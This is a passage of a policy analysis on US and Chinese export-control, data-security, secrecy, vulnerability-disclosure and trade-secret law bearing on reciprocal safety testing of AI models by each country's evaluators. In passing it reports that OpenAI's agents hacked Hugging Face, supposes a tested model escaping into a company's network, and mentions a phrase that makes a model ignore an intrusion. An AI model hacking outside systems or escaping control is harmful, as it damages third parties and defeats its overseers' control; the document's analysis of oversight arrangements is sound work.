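The table assumes that the institute is civilian. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, a company needs a licence to export any item subject to the EAR, even one that is not on the control list, if it knows the item is meant for military-intelligence use in China. The requirement would therefore cover model weights sent to a Chinese institute that worked for military intelligence, even though the control list has no entry for weights.

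A 2021 BIS rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, goes further by restricting American companies' and citizens' support for military-intelligence bodies even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. So an American company could not avoid the rule by arguing that API access is a service and not an export. Helping such a body fine-tune a model would be an especially clear case of support.

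State funding alone does not make a university or civilian research institute a military-intelligence body. But BIS can require a licence because of a risk of diversion, without showing that the institute itself works for the army. American officials who assume that a Chinese state laboratory shares its findings with military intelligence could therefore require a licence at every level of access.

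### How Washington could authorise an exchange

Existing law gives the US government several ways to permit an exchange. If the exchange involved only API queries, BIS could issue a new advisory opinion confirming that they are not exports. This would be quick but would leave the status of dangerous answers and deeper access unclear.

The letter of 26 June could serve as a template for specific permission. Commerce could name a Chinese institute in an annex, along with its staff, the model and the dates of the test. The department has already shown that it can make such an exception within two weeks. But it would have to drop the clause that lets it change the list at any time, or at least promise to let a test in progress finish. Otherwise China might reveal its test questions and then lose access before the test is finished.

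An ordinary licence would be slower but would have broader support within the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, whereas Commerce can send an "is informed" letter without their approval. A licence could specify whether the visitors may fine-tune the model, which internal data they may see and which results they may take home. The company would normally have to apply for the licence, so a diplomatic agreement alone would not be enough.

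For regular exchanges, BIS could publish a rule exempting tests that met agreed conditions. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to define which models cause concern. With both measures in place, companies would know in advance which models needed permission and how a test could qualify for the exemption. China would also learn which models the US government restricts.

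None of these steps by Commerce would cover weapons data that falls under the State Department's separate rules for defence exports. The State Department has long refused to license such exports to China. The two governments would probably have to leave missile design and similar subjects out of the tests, or keep the Chinese team from seeing the answers.

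## Chinese data-security, secrecy and technology-export law

A joint test would have to comply with Chinese law as well as get a US licence, because Chinese law also applies to what enters and leaves China. The Chinese rules put few limits on queries through an API but are much stricter about training data, software flaws and what visitors learn on site. Some are so vague that a Chinese company would want official approval even for access that no written rule forbids.

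### Is a testing institute a law-enforcement body?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) of the Chinese firm Global Law Office stress that the article covers "any organizations or individuals". It has no exception for harmless data, so if it applied to a foreign testing institute, a Chinese company would need approval to hand over even a table of test scores. Fines run up to 5 million yuan, and in serious cases the company can lose its business licence.

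The law does not define what counts as a law-enforcement body. On an ordinary reading CAISI isn't one, because it cannot fine, search or prosecute anyone and it tests models under voluntary agreements. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a rule that lets a company refuse a foreign order by citing its own country's law, but a voluntary test involves no such order.

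A cautious Chinese lawyer could still object that CAISI shares a department with the officials who enforce export controls, so data given to its testers might reach those officials. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) raised the possibility that the restriction extends even to foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes.

A recent case suggests that Beijing cares most about compulsion. On 19 August 2026 the Justice Ministry found that the European Union had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in its investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin. The EU was investigating under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which penalises companies that don't cooperate. The ministry relied on regulations other than Article 36, but the case shows how it regards foreign officials who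 gather information from Chinese companies. An exchange agreement could reduce the risk by barring CAISI from passing Chinese test data to enforcement officials. Washington would find that hard to promise, since other agencies take part in CAISI's evaluations.

Chinese officials have much easier access to the same data. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text, China Daily, 2021) allows public-security and national-security agencies to obtain data for national security or criminal investigations, and requires organisations to cooperate. American evaluators who send questions to a server in Shanghai should therefore assume that the Ministry of State Security can read them.

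### Important data and transfers abroad

Even if Article 36 does not apply, some data needs clearance before it leaves China. The Data Security Law gives the strictest protection to "core data", which concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. Below that is "important data", and Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) notes that local governments and industry regulators decide what counts as important. State Council regulations in force since January 2025 describe it as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused.

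An organisation must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before sending important data abroad. The same applies if, within a year, it sends abroad personal information on more than a million people, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. The regulator has 45 working days to finish the assessment after accepting the application, and longer in complicated cases. Under Article 24 of the Data Security Law, the government can also review any data processing that might affect national security, and its decision is final.

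The Cyberspace Administration relaxed these rules in March 2024. A company no longer has to treat data as important unless a regulator has notified the company or publicly listed the data as important. Data from academic cooperation is exempt from the assessment if it contains neither personal information nor important data.

Chinese law should usually allow ordinary test logs to leave the country. If an American team asks a Chinese model 10,000 questions about biology, the log contains the team's questions and the model's answers, and probably no regulator has listed either as important data. A company would need an assessment before letting foreign evaluators search its raw training text, because a dataset collected from the web almost certainly contains personal information on more than a million people. It could instead give them a percentage breakdown of the sources.

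Under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, data stored on a server in China still counts as going abroad if overseas institutions or individuals can query or download it. A visiting team working in Shanghai might also count as overseas individuals. A 2024 national standard lists data about export-restricted technology as a possible kind of "important data", so technical records of a model on the export catalogue could need clearance under both the data rules and the technology-export rules.

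The Cybersecurity Law imposes the assessment on operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and requires them to store important data in China. The legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The amendments took effect in January 2026. They call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but do not provide for foreign testing. They also let officials pursue people abroad who endanger China's network security in ways other than attacking critical infrastructure, which was all the old text covered. If a model being tested by an American institute escaped into a Chinese company's network, officials could now more easily hold the institute liable.

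### Secrets and visiting staff

The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, protects matters that an authority has classified. Article 64 adds a lower category, "work secrets", for information that is not a state secret but would have "certain adverse effects" if it leaked. It applies to state organs and units that handle state secrets, so it would affect a government research institute more than an ordinary AI company. The institute's testing plans, its assessment of a model's weaknesses and its correspondence with a ministry could be work secrets.

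The Chinese side might therefore reveal less than the visitors expect. An engineer from a private company could probably explain how the company tested its model. A scientist from a state laboratory at the same meeting would have to consider whether the laboratory's results were work secrets, and would be safest saying nothing. Staff with access to state secrets also need approval to leave the country, which could determine whom China sent to test an American model.

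Visitors to China would worry more about the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in April 2023. It defines espionage to include stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing state secrets or other "documents, data, materials or articles" that concern national security and interests. The law doesn't specify which items fall into this second category. This part of the definition can apply to foreigners who don't work for an intelligence agency.

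A test that stayed within written permission should not meet the definition, because nobody would be stealing or illegally providing anything. But evaluators look for the unexpected. A visiting team with permission to study how a model handles biology questions might find that the model has memorised a military document. The team would have found it honestly, but holding it could expose them to an accusation of espionage. An agreement should include a procedure for such cases. The team might have to stop, seal the log and call a named Chinese official, who would confirm in writing that the discovery was lawful.

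Under Article 25, state security officers may inspect the electronic devices of people and organisations with the approval of a senior local official. Visitors who don't bring their own devices, and who work on machines that both sides have checked, have less to lose in such an inspection. They would still be at personal risk, since officials can stop a foreigner from leaving the country during a case.

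### Flaws found in a joint test

Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, would give Beijing an advantage whenever a test in China uncovered a flaw. Article 7 requires the provider of a network product to report a vulnerability in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Article 9 prohibits anyone from giving details of an unpublished vulnerability to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider.

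In practice, the answer depends on whose product has the flaw.

| The flaw is in | Duty to tell the Chinese ministry | Who abroad may learn the details before publication |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese model under test | The company, within two days, if the flaw counts as a vulnerability | Nobody |
| Another Chinese company's software | That company, within two days of learning | Nobody |
| An American company's software sold in China | That company, within two days of learning | The American company |

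The regulations cover hardware and software but do not mention AI models. A phrase that makes a model ignore an intrusion might count as a software vulnerability or only as bad behaviour, so a careful company would report it. If an American team found such a phrase in a model in Shanghai, the Chinese government could know within two days, but the team could not lawfully tell the US government. An agreement to keep the details in a safe for 90 days would not release the company from its duty to report.

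If the flaw is in American software, the team could lawfully get around the ban by telling the American company, which could then warn its own government. But if the company sells the product in China, it would also have to report the flaw to the Chinese ministry. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that reports from that ministry's database go to bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security. A flaw that American evaluators discovered could therefore be used to attack American networks before anyone repaired it.

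Officials also expect more than the text requires. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. The two-day reporting duty did not clearly apply to Alibaba Cloud, which had found the flaw but did not provide the software. Because of this case, a Chinese laboratory that took part in a joint test would report everything.

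### Which AI technologies are on the export list

China controls technology exports under two systems. One is the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technical data about them. The law applies when an item leaves China and when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreigner. The rule on providing items to foreigners resembles the American rule on deemed exports, and could cover a conversation with a foreigner in Shanghai. But no public list under this law appears to include large language models in general.

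The other system is a catalogue that the commerce and science ministries maintain. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 version, which has a list of technologies that may not be exported and a much longer list of restricted technologies. Restricted technologies need an export licence, according to China Daily's *New catalogue of technologies prohibited and restricted from export published* (2025). The catalogue has restricted personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020, which complicated the sale of TikTok, but the 2025 version has no general entry for large models.

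On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed to change that with Announcement No. 48, which would add 23 AI technologies. The table lists the proposed entries that matter most for testing.

| | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on core data | Trained on important data, or at least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |
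| Agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that can, for example, plan chains of 20 or more subtasks or coordinate 60 or more agents, at set levels of success |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |

Rong Zhihui (2026), in the magazine *Southern Window*, identified the models the draft would cover. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would affect ERNIE 5.0 most, because it exempts technology that is already public and Baidu has not published the model's weights.

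The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final version since. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases by notice. When registering, exporters must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country and for what use, but registration is not a licence.

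### Using a model is not exporting it

China's Commerce Ministry has said more clearly than the US government whether API access counts as an export. In official answers published with the draft, its spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but using it through an API, an app or a website does not.

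The answers don't mention testing. If American civilian evaluators tested a closed Chinese model above the thresholds, the draft and the other laws would probably apply as follows.

| Level of access | Technology export under the draft? | Main obstacle in other Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| API queries | No | Security agencies can obtain the logs |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Probably not, since the weights stay in China | The same, and the logs now include the evaluators' answers |
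| Internals | Depends on how much technical data leaves | That data might be "important" |
| Weights on a site in China | Probably not, if only a report leaves | Counter-Espionage Law, vulnerability rules |
| Weights in a third country | Yes | Data rules, if technical records go too |

Access to internals has the least certain legal status, since exporting large volumes of activations could transfer part of the restricted technology. On-site access is also uncertain because evaluators who have loaded the weights would go home knowing the architecture, and the ministry could treat that knowledge as a technical service or another kind of transfer. Using a neutral facility in Singapore would solve some problems of trust, but sending the model there would be an export that requires a licence.

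Hacking tests may also conflict with the export rules. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code, and an evaluator might ask a model to write such code. The ministry says the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology, so they presumably wouldn't cover code samples written by the model. A Chinese company would be wise to get written confirmation of this before letting Americans test a model without safeguards.

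### Chinese evaluators and an American model

A Chinese institute testing an American model has to send its questions abroad, but not any Chinese model technology. At the black-box level, the main limit is secrecy law. The institute could not send a question based on classified research, and a state body would also have to check its questions for work secrets. Questions from textbooks would cause no difficulty.

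The vulnerability rules complicate a natural test of hacking skill, which is to give the model software with an unpublished flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. A Chinese institute that described the flaw in a prompt would be disclosing it to an American company, which the rules allow only if that company makes the software. Providing the software without a description might be lawful, but the American company would learn of the flaw if the model found it. Evaluators can avoid the problem by planting artificial flaws in practice software.

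Fine-tuning exposes more, because the institute would upload answers as well as questions. A hundred solved problems from a government virology laboratory could easily include important data or secrets, while problems from published papers would not. With internals access, the institute might send little more than a probe or a short program, unless it brought its own system for finding software flaws. That system could be a restricted technology, and running it on American servers would be an export.

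To visit an American site, the institute would have to clear its staff, their notes and any test software they carried. It could bring the results back to China without a Chinese export licence, since the catalogue does not restrict imports of information. China's security agencies could then access the results, and American officials would have to plan for that.

### Why publishing can be easier than a briefing

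Under the draft, Baidu would need a licence to install ERNIE 5.0 on a single American server for CAISI. If it published the weights instead, it would qualify for an automatic licence, which the Commerce Ministry describes as approval more or less on application, and CAISI could then download the model. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) (roughly, "China restricts or bans exports of 40 AI, biomedical and solar technologies") likewise reported that earlier open releases are exempt and future ones get automatic licences.

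An open release wins users abroad and, unlike a private transfer, gives no single government an advantage. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, also defended openness on safety grounds. It argued that because testing a model costs far less than training one, open weights allow more research institutes and even government departments to run safety tests. The account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered for open release and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

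The exemption covers public information, but a briefing is useful mainly for information that hasn't been published. DeepSeek's weights are on the internet, but its training code, rejected experiments and internal safety tests mostly aren't. An engineer who explained to American officials how the company removed knowledge of pathogens from a model might be transferring restricted technology or important data, even though anyone can download the model. If the company published the explanation as a paper, it would enter the public domain. Publication would not solve the problem for the most sensitive models, because a model trained on core data would be on the prohibited list and presumably could not get an automatic licence.

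### What officials discourage

In the best-known case of Beijing blocking an AI transfer, it used a security review of foreign investment rather than the catalogue or other export controls (Trivium China, *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*). Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for at least $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported prohibition of an AI acquisition under the 2021 review measures. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

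The investment rules would not apply to a test, because a test gives nobody ownership of a company. Companies will still draw a lesson from the case, because the agency's one-line statement did not say what technology it wanted to protect, and moving abroad had not put the company out of the agency's reach. Officials had also reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). Around the same time, agencies told Moonshot and another AI company, Stepfun, to refuse American investment unless they had advance clearance, Bloomberg reported, as cited by Quartz (2026).

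No published rule required that clearance. An AI company that had received such an instruction about money would be unlikely to let American government evaluators examine an unreleased model just because its own lawyers thought the law allowed it. It would ask officials first, and an official who said yes would be taking a risk with little to gain. If approval is left to officials' discretion, private companies will probably offer foreign evaluators only the public API.

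### How Beijing could authorise an exchange

The laws allow for approval. Article 36 lists treaties, equality and reciprocity as grounds for handling foreign requests, so an agreement with Washington could specify the data each institute may receive. It could also state that neither institute is a judicial or law-enforcement body. The Commerce Ministry's answers on the draft already endorse dialogue with other countries on the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control, which gives officials some political cover.

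For deeper access, the ministry could extend its automatic licences to agreed safety tests. The draft already provides these licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, and a joint test might qualify as either. The draft would also give easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, but this would not help countries outside it. For logs and technical records, the two sides could use a free-trade zone. These zones may publish their own lists of data that needs an assessment, and data not on the list can leave China without one. Shanghai has both such a zone and the laboratory that does the most relevant testing.

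The ban on sharing unpublished vulnerabilities has no exception for foreign governments, so Beijing would have to write one. A workable exception would let both governments learn of a serious flaw at the same time. Visiting evaluators would also need a written assurance from the Ministry of State Security, because a Commerce Ministry permit would do little to protect them in an espionage investigation.

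None of China's testing bodies can grant all the necessary approvals. The China AI Safety and Development Association has no licensing powers, and the approvals belong to at least five authorities, which cover commerce, data, industry, state secrets and state security. Unless the State Council or the party leadership put one of them in charge, each could wait for the others. For an ordinary technology-export licence, the commerce ministry has 30 working days to decide whether a company may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign side, and another 15 to issue the licence after they sign a contract. If the Cyberspace Administration then took its 45 working days to review the data, the approvals would take 90 working days in total, while the test itself might take 20.

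## Trade secrets and the consent of companies

Permits from both governments would not be enough to give evaluators access, because companies own the models. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers who let assessors see non-public information usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A government that promised a rival access to a closed model would have to persuade, pay or force the company to provide it. How hard that would be depends on what the company could lose and whether the law would protect its secrets once a foreign official had seen them.

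### What makes information a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Unlike a patent, it needs no registration, and it lasts until the secret gets out. Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization, whose agreement on intellectual property sets three conditions for protection. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have a holder who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

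The third condition, that the owner take measures to protect the secret, matters most for a test. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires "reasonable measures". China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires "corresponding" measures, and in 2020 the Supreme People's Court listed examples, including confidentiality agreements, limits on visitors, and encryption. Chinese courts also consider whether the measures match the value of the secret, so a company would have to guard its best model more closely than a less valuable secret, such as a price list.

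Publication ends the protection. DeepSeek can't claim as a secret the weights that anyone can download, though its unpublished training code may still qualify.

Both countries also allow people to work out a secret from a product they obtained lawfully. A visiting institute that calculated a model's width from log-probabilities might therefore not have stolen a trade secret, unless it had promised not to attempt such calculations. An access agreement should include that promise.

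### Would a test forfeit the protection?

A company can usually show a trade secret to a supplier under a confidentiality agreement without losing its rights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their property right if they disclose a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. Chinese evaluators who signed a confidentiality agreement would have that obligation, so the company should keep its rights.

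But if a training method leaked from a Chinese institute to an American start-up and the company that owned it sued, the start-up could argue that the institute's promise was worthless and that the company had known it. If the company were Anthropic, the start-up could quote Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which warns that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic would then find it hard to argue that getting a Chinese institute's signature was a reasonable measure to protect the secret.

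A company's trade secrets would be safer if it relied on more than a signed agreement, for example by running the test in an enclave or searching the visitors. I think an American court would probably accept a tightly controlled visit as reasonable protection, but I'm much less sure about an API account that showed raw reasoning and log-probabilities.

Congress could pass a law saying that a company does not waive trade-secret protection by disclosing information in an approved safety test. Federal law already says this about information given to prosecutors or the court in a trade-secret prosecution. China could pass a similar law. The company would then keep its right to sue, but a lawsuit could not undo what a competitor in Shanghai had already learned about its method.

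### What each level exposes

| Information | How visitors could get it | Can it be a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Every level of access | Hardly, once any customer can get them; more plausibly before release |
| Safeguard design | Black-box tests with filters on and off; fine-tuning | Yes, but visitors can infer some of it |
| Architecture | Internals or weights; partly from log-probabilities | Yes, if unpublished |
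| Training methods | Documents, checkpoints and conversations with staff | Yes, if unpublished |
| Weights | On-premise weight access | Yes, unless the company has released them |

METR tests models for several competing companies and must rank their secrets to protect them. METR (2026) places architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category. The next category includes outputs from unreleased models, hidden reasoning, and the keys to models without safeguards. The ranking does not mention weights. Several AI companies saw the post before METR published it, so the order is probably close to their own. OpenAI also asked researchers to withhold the widths of two of its models, which suggests that it guards architecture closely.

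Stealing a model's weights would cause the largest immediate loss, because the thief could use the model at once. But newer models would overtake it, perhaps within a year, while a good training method could improve every model the thief built afterwards. A method is also easier to carry out of a building. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could pass know-how between them without meaning to. Staff of the Shanghai AI Laboratory could bring that know-how to their own models when they returned to work.

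### Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its existing ban on customers in China to organisations under Chinese control anywhere in the world. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in regions Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic feared that such customers could build applications for hostile militaries and intelligence services, or use distillation to improve their own models.

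The restriction is part of the customer's contract, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* incorporate the company's policy on supported regions. In November 2026, around the time the changes described in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect, Russian media reported the restriction as a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before.

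Enforcement is uneven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had got around the ban through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic responded by trying harder to detect them.

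A Chinese state institute would fail the location test, and a subsidiary in Singapore would fail the ownership test. Anthropic could waive its own rule in a separate contract, but its worry about compelled data-sharing applies even more strongly to a state body. The company would have to explain why it was giving an unreleased model, possibly without safeguards, to an organisation it would refuse as a customer. It could answer that a customer may use the model for almost anything, while an evaluator would run only agreed tests. That would be reasonable for 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but not for three weeks of open-ended fine-tuning.

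### Which promises could a company enforce?

If a Chinese official tested an American model and then disclosed its architecture to a Chinese developer, the American company's first remedy would be to sue the official's institute for breach of its confidentiality agreement. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, US courts can hear a case against a foreign state or its agencies only if an exception applies, such as a waiver of immunity or a dispute over commercial activity. A safety test is not obviously commercial, so the agreement would need an express waiver. China's immunity law, in force since 2024, has similar exceptions, so a Chinese company would want the same waiver from CAISI.

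Even if the company won its case, it would have to find assets it could legally seize. The institute could instead deposit money with a bank in a third country and agree to arbitration there. The company could then claim that money, but it would still have to prove where the leak came from.

Criminal penalties mainly constrain each country's own officials. A US federal employee who discloses business secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. This would deter a CAISI employee from selling a Chinese company's secrets, but it might not stop the employee from following instructions to give them to the National Security Agency, because the law might authorise that disclosure.

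Chinese officials have confidentiality duties too. In a 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to prohibit officials from disclosing business secrets without authorisation, and to keep those secrets from outside experts who compete with the owner. The second promise would help protect secrets from the Shanghai laboratory. But both promises concern information submitted in official proceedings, and a voluntary test may not count as one. An American company would also depend on Chinese authorities to punish a violation.

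American prosecutors could charge the official with economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison, but the United States and China have no extradition treaty. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, went to prison for trying to steal aviation secrets, but only because Belgium arrested and extradited him in 2018. He returned to China in a 2024 prisoner exchange.

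The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure, and China's rules on government information offer similar protection. These exemptions would prevent a journalist or competitor from getting the evaluators' report simply by requesting it, but they would not stop a government from using the report itself.

Rules on changing jobs are weaker still. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. China allows such agreements to last up to two years for staff who know secrets, if the employer compensates them during that time. A Chinese institute could sign these agreements with its evaluators, but the American company could not make the institute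 enforce them. Choosing an institute that doesn't build models would protect the company better.

A visiting institute could also leak secrets by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes several precautions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that even saying they don't have access to something can give information away.

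METR still had two security incidents in 2026. In March, an attacker stole a key for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so many credits. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's systems while a bug left some sensitive outputs accessible. METR found no sign that the hackers obtained any of these outputs. A government institute testing a rival's best model would attract attackers with more resources.

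### The OpenAI dismissals

Companies and evaluators can agree on terms when both are in the same country. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. Each company could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to METR.

OpenAI's relations with METR became more contentious after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and OpenAI brought METR in to investigate. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the operation. He asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything.

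At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not say what information was involved.

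The researchers gave a different account, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three feared that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

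The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Korbak is right. If OpenAI is right, three experienced researchers broke rules that it considers clear, but if Korbak is right, someone whose job was to talk to an evaluator could not tell which conversations were safe. Either way, an engineer would have good reason to say very little to a visiting Chinese team.

The engineer would risk prosecution as well as losing their job. American law protects employees who confidentially report suspected lawbreaking to US officials or a lawyer, but this protection doesn't cover reports to a foreign official. An employee who gave away secrets without the company's permission, intending to benefit a foreign government, could be charged with economic espionage. In China, illegally providing business secrets to a foreign organisation can bring five years in prison, or more in serious cases.

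Each company should give its staff a written list of what they may discuss with evaluators, and refer every other question to one liaison. The list should include a promise that nobody will be dismissed or prosecuted for an answer within its limits. Evaluators would then lose the informal conversations in which engineers often mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

### Can a government compel access?

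The US government has more power to stop a company from sharing a model than to make it share one. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that required developers to report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Using the same law to make companies admit Chinese evaluators would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to argue that showing a model to a rival served national defence. Blumenthal has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would make independent audits mandatory, but it would be far easier to make a company accept an American auditor than a Chinese one.

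A government that compelled a company to grant access might also have to compensate it. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in pesticide data that the company had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking if the company had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress had announced that the agency might disclose it, because the company had accepted that condition in return for permission to sell its products.

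If CAISI passed on secrets that a company had given it in confidence, the company could have a legal claim. Congress could avoid this by making foreign testing a published condition for releasing powerful models. But that would amount to a licensing system, and the June 2026 order states that it does not create one.

The government could instead offer to cover a company's losses. If the company put the chance of a leak from one visit at 2 per cent and the damage at $5 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million. For black-box tests of a model already on sale, both numbers would be far smaller, and the company might need no payment. US officials generally cannot promise unlimited compensation without authority from Congress, so they would have to cap the offer or get that authority first.

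Beijing could force access more easily. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and officials can also press companies that depend on them for permits. A Chinese company could in theory seek compensation, but few would sue over a decision that the party leadership supported.

A company that is ordered to give foreign evaluators access can still make their test useless. It could supply poor documentation, answer questions slowly or send staff who know little about the model. If missing passwords held up the evaluators for five days of a 20-day test, they would lose a quarter of their time and would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate. Both governments would therefore do better to get a company's written consent before they promise anyone access to its model. The consent should name the model version, the permitted operations and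 the people who may see the results. The company should also check its contracts with cloud providers and data suppliers, since some of the secrets at the test site may belong to them.

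## Equal terms between rivals with unequal models

If both governments issued the permits and the companies consented, Washington and Beijing would still have to agree on what makes an exchange fair. Identical promises would not make it fair, because companies in the two countries release their models differently. Most leading American models are closed, while China is seeking users worldwide with open ones, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). CAISI can download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and study its weights without permission, but a Chinese institute cannot do the same with Claude, and Anthropic would not even sell it an account.

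### What American evaluators already have

If each government let the other's evaluators examine the weights of its best released model on the owner's premises, the Americans would travel to Beijing to inspect files they already had, while the Chinese would gain access to some of the most valuable files in American industry. A mutual promise of API access would be lopsided in the same way, though the American company would risk less.

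Downloading a model also spares American evaluators most of the drawbacks of a visit. They can ask classified questions without leaving a record on a Chinese server, they know exactly which file they are testing, and nobody sets a deadline. They still lack closed models such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, any model before its release, checkpoints from before the safety training, and the companies' internal test results.

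A Chinese negotiator could argue that China has already made its concession, because Chinese companies published their models' weights, and that the United States now owes one. An American could reply that the companies did so to win customers, and that everyone received the weights, including criminals. The American reply is stronger for past releases, which nobody can take back, but China could restrict future ones. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that some experts thought Xi hinted at such restrictions in a speech about keeping AI under human control.

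The two sides also disagree about whose companies face stricter rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in late August the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian demanded that, before any "substantive" talks, the United States prove its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. But the Center for American Progress concludes that Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do, because the American framework for testing new models exempts Chinese open-weight models.

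### Three standards of equality

The simplest standard is to give both sides the same level of access. It is easy to write down, and each government can quickly see whether the other has broken it. But the same access can be much more valuable to one side than to the other.

The governments could instead try to equalise what each side learns. One measure is the chance that evaluators would detect a dangerous ability if the model had it. With invented numbers, an exchange of API access might look like this:

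| | Chance of detection before | With API access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans testing an open Chinese model | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Chinese testing a closed American model | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

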